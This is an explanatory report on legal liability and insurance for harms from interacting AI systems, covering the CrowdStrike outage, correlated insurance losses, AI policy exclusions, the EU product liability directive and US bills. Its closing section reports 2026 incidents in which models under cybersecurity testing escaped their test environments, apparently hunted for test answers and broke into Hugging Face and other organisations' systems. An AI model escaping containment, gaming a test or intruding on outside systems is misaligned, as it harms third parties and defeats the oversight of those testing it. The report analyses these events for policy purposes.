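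This rule could matter a lot for interacting AI systems, which often cause purely financial harm, as in the flash crash. Replacing negligence with strict liability would not necessarily help the victims, because courts applying Georgia law have used the rule to reject strict liability claims too. A legislature that wanted AI deployers to pay for purely financial losses would have to say so explicitly.

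In May 2025, the judge dismissed part of Delta's case but let it pursue claims of computer trespass and gross negligence, which is a much more serious failure of care than ordinary negligence. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that a narrower version of the fraud claim also survived, but Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that she dismissed the fraud allegations and that the contract will probably cap any damages. Georgia judges can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain to fail, so the ruling is little indication of who will win. In its accounts for the quarter to April 2026, CrowdStrike reported that the two sides were still gathering evidence.

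Passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike to limit their claims, but a federal court still dismissed their class action in June 2025. According to CrowdStrike (2025), the court ruled that the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims about airline services, even when the defendant is not an airline. The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal without giving reasons.

CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, reports that the incident and related matters cost the company, net of insurance, $60.1 million in the financial year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the next. Another $18.1 million in the following quarter brings the total to about $196 million, less than 4% of what Parametrix estimates the outage cost the largest companies. Much of the $196 million probably went to lawyers and other advisers rather than victims. CrowdStrike has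 also offered settlements to some customers, but the amounts are too small to matter to its accounts, and its insurers will pay all of them.

These figures exclude the concessions CrowdStrike made to keep its customers and any business it lost. Those costs may have given it a stronger reason to test its updates than the threat of damages did. But customers can impose them only if they know whom to blame, which was easy after this outage and would be harder after a failure involving several companies' AI agents.

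### Why more customers don't make the insurer safe

An insurer doesn't need to know which customers will have a loss if it can predict the average loss closely. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the loss on one policy, which measures how widely it varies. Let *ρ* be the correlation between losses on any two policies, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

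With *n* policies, the variance of the total loss has two parts. The policies' own variances add up to *nσ²*. Each policy also varies together with the *n* − 1 others, which adds *n(n − 1)ρσ²*. Dividing the sum by *n²* and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average loss:

*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the second term under the square root shrinks toward zero, but the first does not. The table shows the effect on insurers of different sizes.

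| Number of policies | Spread of the average loss if *ρ* = 0 | Spread if *ρ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10*σ* | 0.33*σ* |
| 10,000 | 0.01*σ* | 0.32*σ* |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001*σ* | 0.32*σ* |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between policyholders' losses leaves an insurer with 10,000 policies facing about as much risk per policy as one with ten unrelated policies, and selling more policies hardly reduces that risk.

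A hypothetical insurer covers 10,000 companies that use AI agents, each for a loss of $1 million. In 99 years out of 100, about 70 companies have a loss and the insurer pays $70 million. In the other year, a faulty update to a popular model causes losses at 3,200 companies and the insurer owes $3.2 billion. The correlation between any two companies' losses is about 0.1. The average cost is still only about $100 million a year, or $10,000 per policy.

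An insurer that charged $10,000 would therefore collect $100 million a year and need another $3.1 billion in the bad year. If investors wanted 10% a year for keeping that money ready, the premium would have to rise to about $41,000. Shavell argues for compulsory insurance on the assumption that premiums equal expected losses, so that firms leave the market only if they do more harm than good. At $41,000, some firms that do more good than harm would leave too.

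The insurer could instead limit each policy to $100,000. Its bill in the bad year would fall to $320 million, which it could raise much more easily. But the policyholders would have to pay the other $2.9 billion, and if they couldn't, the people they had harmed would bear the loss.

### Why AI agents may fail together

Many companies' agents run on the same few models. When a developer changes a model, the behaviour of thousands of agents may change on the same day, much as one Falcon update reached millions of computers. A false message that deceives one agent is also likely to deceive others built on the same model. Even agents that are working properly may all respond to the same news by trying to sell, buy or cancel at once.

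Interaction between AI systems can spread the loss further. At the clinic, the update to the AI assistants filled the waiting room because the scheduler had learned to expect cancellations. If 500 clinics used the same scheduler, many could have had crowded waiting rooms that morning. An insurer covering all 500 would have received their claims at the same time, although it had inspected each clinic separately and found nothing wrong.

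Parametrix argues that insurers can manage shared failures by spreading their policies across industries, technology suppliers and company sizes. This would help with AI only up to a point. If the insurer in the example divided its customers equally among four models that failed independently, the spread of its average loss would halve. Reducing the spread to a tenth would take 100 such models, far more than there are leading developers. Customers on different models may also deal with one another, so one model's failure could still cause losses among users of the others.

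Sharing a model can be reasonable because a large developer can pay for more testing than a small one. Its model may therefore fail less often, even though each failure affects more people. The insurer then has lower expected losses but larger losses in a bad year. Nir Perry, who runs the cyber-risk company Cyberwrite, made the general point that "expected loss and maximum exposure are different questions".

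### How insurers limit a shared loss

Perry was discussing a more recent outage. In November 2026, a fault at Microsoft cut most users off from their email for nearly 24 hours, according to *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton, 2026). A defective fix to Microsoft's network servers caused the outage, and the company found no sign of an attack.

Cyber policies that cover a failure at an outside supplier usually have a *waiting period*, often 8 to 12 hours, and pay only if the failure lasts longer. This outage lasted longer, but insurers still expected modest claims because not every policy covers an accidental failure at a supplier, and a customer has to prove that it lost income, not just time. The table shows estimates published within days of the outage. The first three come from *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard,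 2026), and the last comes from *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026).

| Estimate by | Insured losses worldwide |
|---|---|
| CyberCube (modelling firm) | Probably under $100 million, at most $350 million |
| Morningstar DBRS (credit rating agency) | $300 million to $500 million |
| Acrisure (insurance broker) | $700 million |
| Euler ILS (investment firm) | $100 million to $1 billion |

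The insurers were in no danger, and even the highest loss estimate was well below the level at which *catastrophe bonds* for cyber losses would pay out. These bonds pass an insurer's worst losses on to investors, who can lose their money if the losses exceed a set amount.

Estimates of the losses still differed by a factor of ten after everyone knew how long the outage had lasted and what had caused it. The insurers could absorb the losses because their policies had waiting periods and other limits, which would have protected them equally well if they had known nothing about Microsoft's servers. An insurer that can keep its losses small this way doesn't have to forecast them very accurately.

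### Writing AI out of the policy

An exclusion goes further than a limit because the insurer pays nothing for the excluded harm. Until recently, most business policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded harm done by it, so they might have paid for such harm. Insurers call this *silent* cover. The law firm Fenwick describes a shift towards wording that grants or, more often, excludes cover for AI.

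In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, from a company's general liability policy. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to policies covering products and completed work.

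In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for policies covering directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits. The exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

Those words could be especially damaging for victims of interaction harms, because a company that used no AI itself might lose its cover if someone else's agent contributed to the loss. The ISO wording may have a similar effect. The form for personal and advertising injury, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI and is not limited to the policyholder's own AI. If the clinic's policy had the broadest version, its insurer could argue that the patient's injury arose out of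 the assistants, even if the clinic's own scheduler was not generative AI. No leading court decision has settled how to read these exclusions.

It is also unclear how many insurers use the ISO forms. Joe Lam, who helped write them, did not know in July 2026. A founder of Testudo, which sells AI cover, had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but he had a financial interest in saying so. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found that the market was divided and had no clear standard, and that policies that don't mention AI could still lead to disputes. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real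 confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Lam defends exclusions as a way to keep insurers in the market. An underwriter who could not exclude AI might refuse to cover a company at all, even against fires and falls. Excluding AI is reasonable for the insurer, but it leaves only the company itself with a financial reason to forecast the AI risk.

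Lawsuits have given insurers another reason to act. A study by the broker Gallagher counted 137% more AI-related lawsuits in 2025 than in 2024. Most AI lawsuits so far have been about issues like copyright, privacy, discrimination and what companies told their shareholders. Insurers therefore seem to be reacting mainly to familiar kinds of claim, and their exclusions will remove cover for harms from interacting AI systems largely as a side effect.

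### Who will insure AI?

As established insurers withdraw, specialists have started to sell the missing cover. Testudo designed its policy for companies that use other firms' generative AI, such as customer service chatbots. It covers injury and property damage caused by relying on the AI's output, as well as financial losses, defamation, copyright claims and leaks of private data. Independent Agent says the insurer Munich Re and Armilla, which sells cover through the Lloyd's of London market, have also introduced generative AI policies.

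Testudo's cover for financial losses matters because a general liability policy mainly covers injury and damage. But Testudo's cover is for losses from "negligent acts, errors, omissions" and false statements arising from AI outputs. An agent might not have made an error in that sense if it did what its owner intended and caused a loss only because of what another agent did next.

Testudo also refuses to insure companies that develop generative AI, sell it as a service, or adapt a general model for a particular use. It says these companies already have cover under policies for technology firms' professional mistakes. That may be true today, but Berkley's absolute exclusion applies to professional liability policies, and Lucas found exclusions spreading in that market. A large developer could therefore lose the cover that insurers like Testudo assume it has. Even the largest policies Weil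 knew of in 2024, worth about $10 billion, would be far too small for the disasters that worry him.

Cover for AI agents is newer still. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, warns that conventional policies were not designed for them. Cyber policies, for example, have to define what counts as a hack, and Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, report that agents have led to new questions about when those policies should pay. An agent that deletes a database it had permission to access may do as much damage as a hacker, even though nobody has broken in.

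Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This plan comes closest to what advocates of liability have in mind, because an insurer that watches the agents could reward careful clients with lower premiums and would lose money if its monitoring failed. But Harbor had raised only $10 million when it announced the plan. Ten claims of $1 million would use that up, so it will need larger insurers to back it if its clients' agents might fail together.

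### Can insurers do the regulator's job?

The case for insurers as private regulators is that they can charge careless customers more, refuse the worst ones and make precautions a condition of cover. They also receive claims from many customers, so they may notice that two products fail when used together before any one customer does. Unlike an official, an insurer loses money when its forecasts are wrong.

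Insurers have weaker reasons to investigate than this suggests. Competitors also benefit from any research an insurer does, and customers may prefer the insurer that asks the fewest questions. Testudo promises that its policy will not involve invasive, time-consuming audits. This is understandable for a company trying to win its first customers, but without an audit Testudo may know little about how carefully those customers run their systems.

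Limits also reduce the insurer's interest in prevention. In the example with 10,000 policyholders, suppose research could halve the chance of the faulty update. With full cover of $1 million per policy, the research would save the insurer about $16 million a year. With cover of $100,000, it would save only $1.6 million, and an insurer that excluded AI would save nothing, though the research would prevent the same amount of harm in every case.

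Cyber insurance offers some evidence on whether insurers recommend the right precautions. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, says that the usual cyber-security measures did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports her view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. She has a product to sell, and the 92% figure depends on which incidents one counts. But her claim about security measures is plausible, since a strong password doesn't stop an agent from making a bad decision with access it already has. An insurer that based its AI premiums on a standard cyber-security checklist would reward customers for the wrong precautions.

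The CrowdStrike outage also shows that an insurer may have no influence over the company that needs to be careful. The most useful precaution was for CrowdStrike to test the update or release it to a few computers first. An airline's insurer had a strong interest in this, but its contract was with the airline. The insurer could have offered a discount to airlines that tried updates on a few machines before installing them everywhere. Delta, however, alleges that CrowdStrike installed the update without its knowledge or consent. If so, Delta could not have earned the discount. CrowdStrike's own insurers were better placed to demand testing, but its contracts capped its liability, so they had much less to lose than its customers did.

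Insurers could still do more about shared failures without predicting each one. An insurer could record which model each customer's agents use and charge more when too many use the same one. In the example with four models, that would give some customers a reason to switch to a less common model and would reduce the insurer's losses in its worst year. Insurers could also require customers to keep a way to work manually, which would help after an outage whatever the cause.

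To predict interaction harm, insurers would need to know which systems their customers' agents deal with and how those systems are changing. Neither the exclusions nor the specialist policies on sale require them to find out. Exclusions may even delay their learning, because an insurer that won't pay for AI losses has little reason to study them and collects few claims it could later use to set prices. A law requiring deployers to buy insurance could force insurers to collect this information, but only if it also barred them from excluding interaction harm.

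## Legislation in the European Union and the United States

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. The European Union never passed one, but it has rewritten its law on defective products. From 9 December 2026, the new law will make software manufacturers liable for some of the harm their products cause. American legislators have introduced some bills that would extend liability for AI and others that would restrict it. Some European lawmakers also want checks before any harm occurs.

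### The law Europe did not pass

The Parliament's plan resembled the one Weil published four years later. An *operator* was, roughly, anyone who controlled the risk of running a system and benefited from its use, so the term covered most deployers. If a system was on an official high-risk list, even a careful operator would owe up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for damage to property. Operators of other systems would escape liability if they could prove they had taken due care. The caps would have made the risk easier to insure, but officials would still have had to predict which kinds of system belonged on the list, and they might well have left off a clinic's appointment scheduler.

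The European Commission proposed a narrower AI Liability Directive in 2022. Victims would still have had to prove negligence under national law, but courts would have helped them with the evidence. If a victim showed that a company had been careless, that the carelessness had probably influenced its AI system's output, and that the output had caused the damage, the court would have presumed that the carelessness had caused the output. This would have done little for the patient at the overbooked clinic, who could not easily show that anyone had been careless.

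The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave Parliament another, more practical reason in October 2026. He said that the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments were reluctant and nobody expected an agreement soon (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

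Socialist and Green members want the directive back. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on the safety of AI systems, is already a full rulebook. But the EU has postponed that law's duties for many high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, also points out that a fine can punish a company without compensating its victims.

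### When software counts as defective

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Manufacturers must pay for harm that a defect causes even if they took every reasonable precaution. A company that sells another firm's software under its own name also counts as a manufacturer.

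A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer under the directive. Weil had complained that American product liability misses such companies because it covers only commercial sellers. In *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian software entrepreneur assumes that tools used only by their maker fall outside the new law. That may be too optimistic, since the directive also applies to products that a business puts into service without selling them.

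A clinic that buys its scheduling software is not a manufacturer, and the directive does not make it liable unless it substantially modifies the software and puts the modified version into use. Without such a modification, a patient would have to sue the clinic under national law. The financial incentive therefore falls mainly on the company that knows how the software works, though the deployer may know much more about which other systems it interacts with.

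The victim must also show that the product was defective. Under the European Union directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider "the reasonably foreseeable effect" of other products that people can be expected to use with it, and how its ability to learn affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

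These provisions give manufacturers a reason to study interactions, but mainly foreseeable ones. Under the directive, a manufacturer may be able to argue that its product was safe enough in any combination a reasonable person would have expected, a defense unavailable to a company that is strictly liable for all the harm its system does.

Manufacturers are normally not liable for a defect that arises after they sell a product, unless it comes from an update they supplied or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If customers started connecting a product to new AI agents and this made it dangerous, its manufacturer could be liable for failing to adapt it. This would be fair only if the manufacturer had time to notice the danger, and it might not, since at the clinic the assistant company's update caused trouble the next morning.

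Manufacturers also escape liability under the *development-risk defence* if they prove that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. A company's failure to read the research is no excuse. But if a whole industry neglects to study how its systems interact, the knowledge may not exist, in which case every company can use the defence. After the first well-documented accident, the defence should become much weaker for companies that still control their products through updates.

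Countries can depart from this defence to some extent. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Croatia, Germany, the Netherlands and six other countries have chosen to keep it, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. The Finnish law would therefore give manufacturers a stronger reason to look for dangers that nobody yet understands.

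### Proving it

An ordinary user cannot see why an AI system acted as it did. If the user has a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and may require it to organise the evidence so that an outsider can understand it. The court can protect trade secrets, but if the manufacturer fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

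The European Union directive contains several other presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can try to rebut:

| What the victim shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
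| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two was too difficult to prove |

The last presumption should help most in AI cases, because the victim does not have to explain how the system works to show that proof is too difficult. The first will be less useful until the AI Act's postponed duties take effect, because companies cannot breach them before then.

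When interacting systems cause harm, a company that the victim has not sued may hold part of the evidence. The directive leaves disclosure by these third parties to national law. A patient who sued only the scheduler's manufacturer might never see the assistant company's record of its update. Suing both companies would solve this only if the patient had a plausible claim against each.

National differences may also matter. According to Freeman and colleagues, Denmark's draft law lets courts order a company to compile new documents from its existing information, while Finland's only lets them order how the company presents evidence it already has. An organised account of how two AI systems affected each other could be far more useful to a court than thousands of pages of logs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that Finland and Sweden propose a less demanding test of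 when proof is too difficult. It is unclear whether the directive allows this, because it generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its own rules.

### Two agents that work as designed

In an invented example, a family has a heating agent that turns off the radiators when it detects an open window. A second agent, from a different company, opens a window when the air becomes humid. One freezing night, the second agent opens a window, so the first turns off the radiators. Relative humidity rises as the room cools, so the window stays open, and by morning a pipe has burst. Both agents did what their makers intended, and the pipe would not have frozen with only one of them running.

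The family could not easily call this an obvious malfunction, but it could still argue that the heating agent was defective because it had no minimum temperature. People often use heating and ventilation products in the same home, and the directive's preamble gives a smart home as its example of products affecting one another. The family could also argue that the other agent should have closed the window during a frost. A court might well accept both arguments, since the danger was foreseeable and either precaution would have been simple.

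If both products were defective, the two companies would be jointly and severally liable, so the family could collect the full amount from either. If only the heating agent was defective, its manufacturer would still owe the full amount, because the directive does not reduce a company's liability when someone else also contributed to the damage. The family would not have to prove what share of the damage each agent caused.

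The patient at the clinic would have a harder case. Suppose the missed treatment made the patient seriously ill, a harm the directive covers. The patient could argue that the scheduler's manufacturer should have expected people to book through AI assistants and should have limited overbooking. But the manufacturer would reply that overbooking had worked well until another company changed its product without warning. The assistant company would reply that its update had removed a nuisance. The update would not by itself make the earlier version defective, because under the directive a better version does not prove a fault in the old one.

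If the court found neither product defective, the patient would receive nothing under the directive, even though the two products had clearly caused the illness together. Joint and several liability would not help the patient, because neither company would be liable.

The result could change if one company sold both agents as a package or authorised the connection between them. That company would then be responsible for a defect in the combination. According to the preamble, a manufacturer does not authorise a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands. This rule is reasonable for a company that cannot supervise every device its customers buy. But it could discourage manufacturers from testing and approving combinations, since approval brings more responsibility than leaving customers to connect the products themselves.

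### Which losses the directive covers

The burst pipe could cause several kinds of loss. The table assumes that both the family and its neighbour own the property listed.

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| The family's floor and furniture | Yes |
| The neighbour's ceiling | Yes |
| A laptop used for both work and leisure | Yes |
| The cost of recovering private photographs from it | Yes |
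| Work files on the same laptop | No |
| The stock of a shop downstairs | No |
| The shop's lost sales while it is closed | No |

Only individuals can claim for their losses under the directive, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for work. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but financial loss alone is not enough for a claim. The previous law also excluded the first €500 of property damage, but Januschewsky notes that the directive removes this threshold.

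These limits weaken the incentive to prevent accidents that hurt businesses. Suppose the family and its neighbour together lose €20,000 and the shop loses €60,000. A €30,000 software improvement that would prevent one such accident would be worth making, but it would save the manufacturers only €20,000 in liability under the directive. The shop could still sue under national law, but it would usually have to prove negligence.

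The directive would have offered little to most of the victims in the earlier cases. Investors in the flash crash and tenants who paid too much rent suffered only financial losses, which it does not cover. Delta could not have claimed for its cancelled flights because it is a company. AI agents that handle money raise the same problem. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells such an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. It also reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses from its agent.

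Where the European Union directive applies, a contract cannot limit what a manufacturer owes the victim. CrowdStrike's contract with Delta shows how much difference such a limit can make. National law cannot cap a manufacturer's liability either, so Trout's proposal to cap what AI developers owe could cover these claims only if EU law changed.

But unlimited liability does little for victims if the manufacturer has no money, and the directive does not require insurance. It allows countries to create funds for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. A Commission report due by December 2030 must cover whether product liability insurance is available. By then, insurers may have excluded AI from many of their policies.

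The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed and supplied outside a business. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. A victim may therefore have to seek compensation from a small company that used an openly available model and cannot pay for the damage.

### Which countries have adopted it

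All 27 EU member states must have national laws implementing the directive in place by 9 December 2026. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August, according to Reed Smith, and twelve other countries had draft laws. France and Austria were among those still preparing drafts, while Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg and Malta had made no publicly known progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky. A victim in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on that country's older law, at least until the new one takes effect.

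Even in Germany, the effect on software companies is uncertain. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects courts will have to decide when software errors justify damages. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December, so these decisions will take time, and insurers will have few to learn from when they first set prices.

### American bills for and against liability

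American liability law comes mainly from the states, although Congress can override it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, resembles the European directive. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers for defective designs or inadequate warnings. A deployer that substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it could be held liable as a developer.

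A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 follows Weil's approach more closely. A developer would be strictly liable if its system injured someone other than the user by doing something that would be negligent or intentionally wrongful if a person did it. The victim would not have to find a mistake in how the developer built the system, which would help when a single agent behaved outrageously for reasons nobody understood.

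The bill might not help the patient at the clinic. It replaces the test of whether the developer was careful with a test of whether the system behaved as a careful person would, and two systems can both pass that test and still do harm together. A human receptionist who overbooked because many patients had cancelled might have acted reasonably, and so might an assistant who stopped making spare reservations.

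The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from many lawsuits over errors their models make when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use them at work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model's abilities and limits. The professionals would remain responsible to their patients and clients.

This division is defensible when a professional can check the system's answer. A doctor, unlike the developer, knows the patient. But the doctor may be unable to check how a diagnostic system will respond to another hospital's scheduling agent, and a description of either system's limits might not mention that interaction. The developer would then have less reason to investigate the interaction, even though the doctor could not.

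Under an early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, private organisations approved by the state would certify AI developers that met their safety standards. Certified developers would have a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This resembles Schwartzstein and Shleifer's proposal to exempt firms from liability if they meet a regulator's standard. The defence would make liability more predictable and might persuade cautious companies to offer useful products.

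A certified developer might have little financial reason to exceed the standard. Like the regulator, a private certifier would have to predict how the system would behave when it interacted with other systems. Kolstad and colleagues' model instead supports a minimum standard that leaves firms open to lawsuits. For AI systems that change every few weeks, the threat of a lawsuit could encourage a developer to investigate dangers that appear after certification.

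The two federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. Developers would still face state liability law if neither passed.

### Checking before anyone is hurt

The German conservative Axel Voss led the Parliament's work on its 2020 request for strict liability. In October 2026, he called for an international inspection system that would require tests before AI systems enter the market, Soares reported. He still wanted liability rules alongside the tests.

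Alexandra Geese, a German Green member, argued in the same debate that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to warnings about advanced AI by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. According to Soares, the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee had earlier that month backed a proposal for an AI agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation.

Tests before release address dangers for which damages work badly, such as catastrophes that would cause more harm than the developer could pay for. A government can prevent that harm by keeping the system off the market, but only if someone recognises the danger in time. As in Arrow and Fisher's argument, delaying release for tests is most valuable if they could reveal something that would change the decision whether to release the system.

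Inspectors could also make liability work better, because their reports might help an insurer tell careful developers from careless ones, or help a court learn what a developer knew before an accident. Inspectors could ask whether a developer tests its agents with those of other companies. But an inspector at one developer would not usually see how thousands of deployers had connected its model to other systems. Voss also proposed incident reports, which could reveal more of these connections if deployers had to file them too.

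If EU or national law set safety requirements for the tests to check, someone harmed by a product that did not meet them could rely on the directive's presumption that the product was defective. If a developer only broke a promise to meet a voluntary standard, that presumption would not apply, but the victim could still use the broken promise as evidence.

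## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026: who would pay

Testing an AI system before release can itself do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing for hacking ability had broken into other organisations' computers. These should be fairly easy cases for liability, because both developers came forward and could probably afford to pay. Even here, a victim could blame several parties and might struggle to prove its case against some of them.

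### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The table combines the two companies' accounts.

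| Developer | Who was affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Models took test answers from its main database |
| OpenAI | Four accounts on four other services | Models used two accounts to help the attack and only read the other two |
| Anthropic | A company with the same name as the test's fictional target | Models took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data |
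| Anthropic | 15 computer systems, one of them a security company's | A model's harmful software ran on them, and it took the security company's passwords |
| Anthropic | A third company | A model broke into an application, then stopped once there was evidence that it was real |

Neither company's statement gives a figure for losses or mentions compensation. Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and a full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). The $100 million was a request, so it doesn't measure what the attack cost.

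Other victims could not have sued at first because they didn't know they had been harmed. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. If developers owed damages for every such incident, they would have less reason to search their old tests for more. A duty to report incidents would help, but California's new law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

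### Lawsuits and investigations

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the harm, give up any wrongful gains, and pay fines of $2,500 per violation. A thousand violations would bring fines of only $2.5 million, and fines would not compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer has.

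*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. But it exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether that exemption covers these tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The victims could not use the EU's product liability directive, because they are organisations.

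A legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued OpenAI in September. It wants a court order to stop the company's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. California's computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission or causes someone else to, so OpenAI could argue that it didn't know what its agents were doing.

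LASST relies on another California law, in force since January, that bars developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law's wording. Even with that defense barred, LASST would still have to show that OpenAI knew about the intrusion. A negligence claim by Hugging Face would avoid this difficulty, because a company can be careless without knowing what its agents are doing.

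### Four possible defendants

A victim could try to recover damages from the developer, the company that ran the test, the supplier of a faulty tool, or the owner of a poorly secured system that the agents passed through. The table compares negligence with strict liability for each.

| Possible defendant | Main question under negligence | Effect of strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Did it contain and monitor its agents carefully? | It pays even if nobody could have foreseen the escape |
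| Test operator | Did it check that the test was sealed off? | It pays even if the developer made the mistake |
| Tool supplier | Should it have found the flaw? | It pays for harm from uses it may not know about |
| Owner of a poorly secured system | Should it have protected the system better? | It pays whenever agents use the system to harm others |

Weil worries that victims of AI accidents will be unable to name a precaution that would have helped. Anthropic has named several, including checking every internet connection before a test and monitoring the test as it runs. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack by OpenAI's agents "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging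 Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company saw signs of trouble beforehand.

OpenAI could reply that its models escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. That is a reasonable defence of the barrier but a weaker defence of the monitoring, since the attack went on for about two and a half days. A careful company might watch its agents closely because any barrier may have unknown flaws.

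Strict liability would spare Hugging Face this argument, but it could also discourage useful tests. Suppose a test is worth $1 million to the public, because it may reveal a dangerous ability, but only $100,000 to the developer. If the test's expected harm to outsiders is $200,000, a strictly liable developer will skip it. This is Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability, applied to safety research. A government could solve the problem by requiring the test and still charging the developer for any harm, which would give the developer a reason to run it safely.

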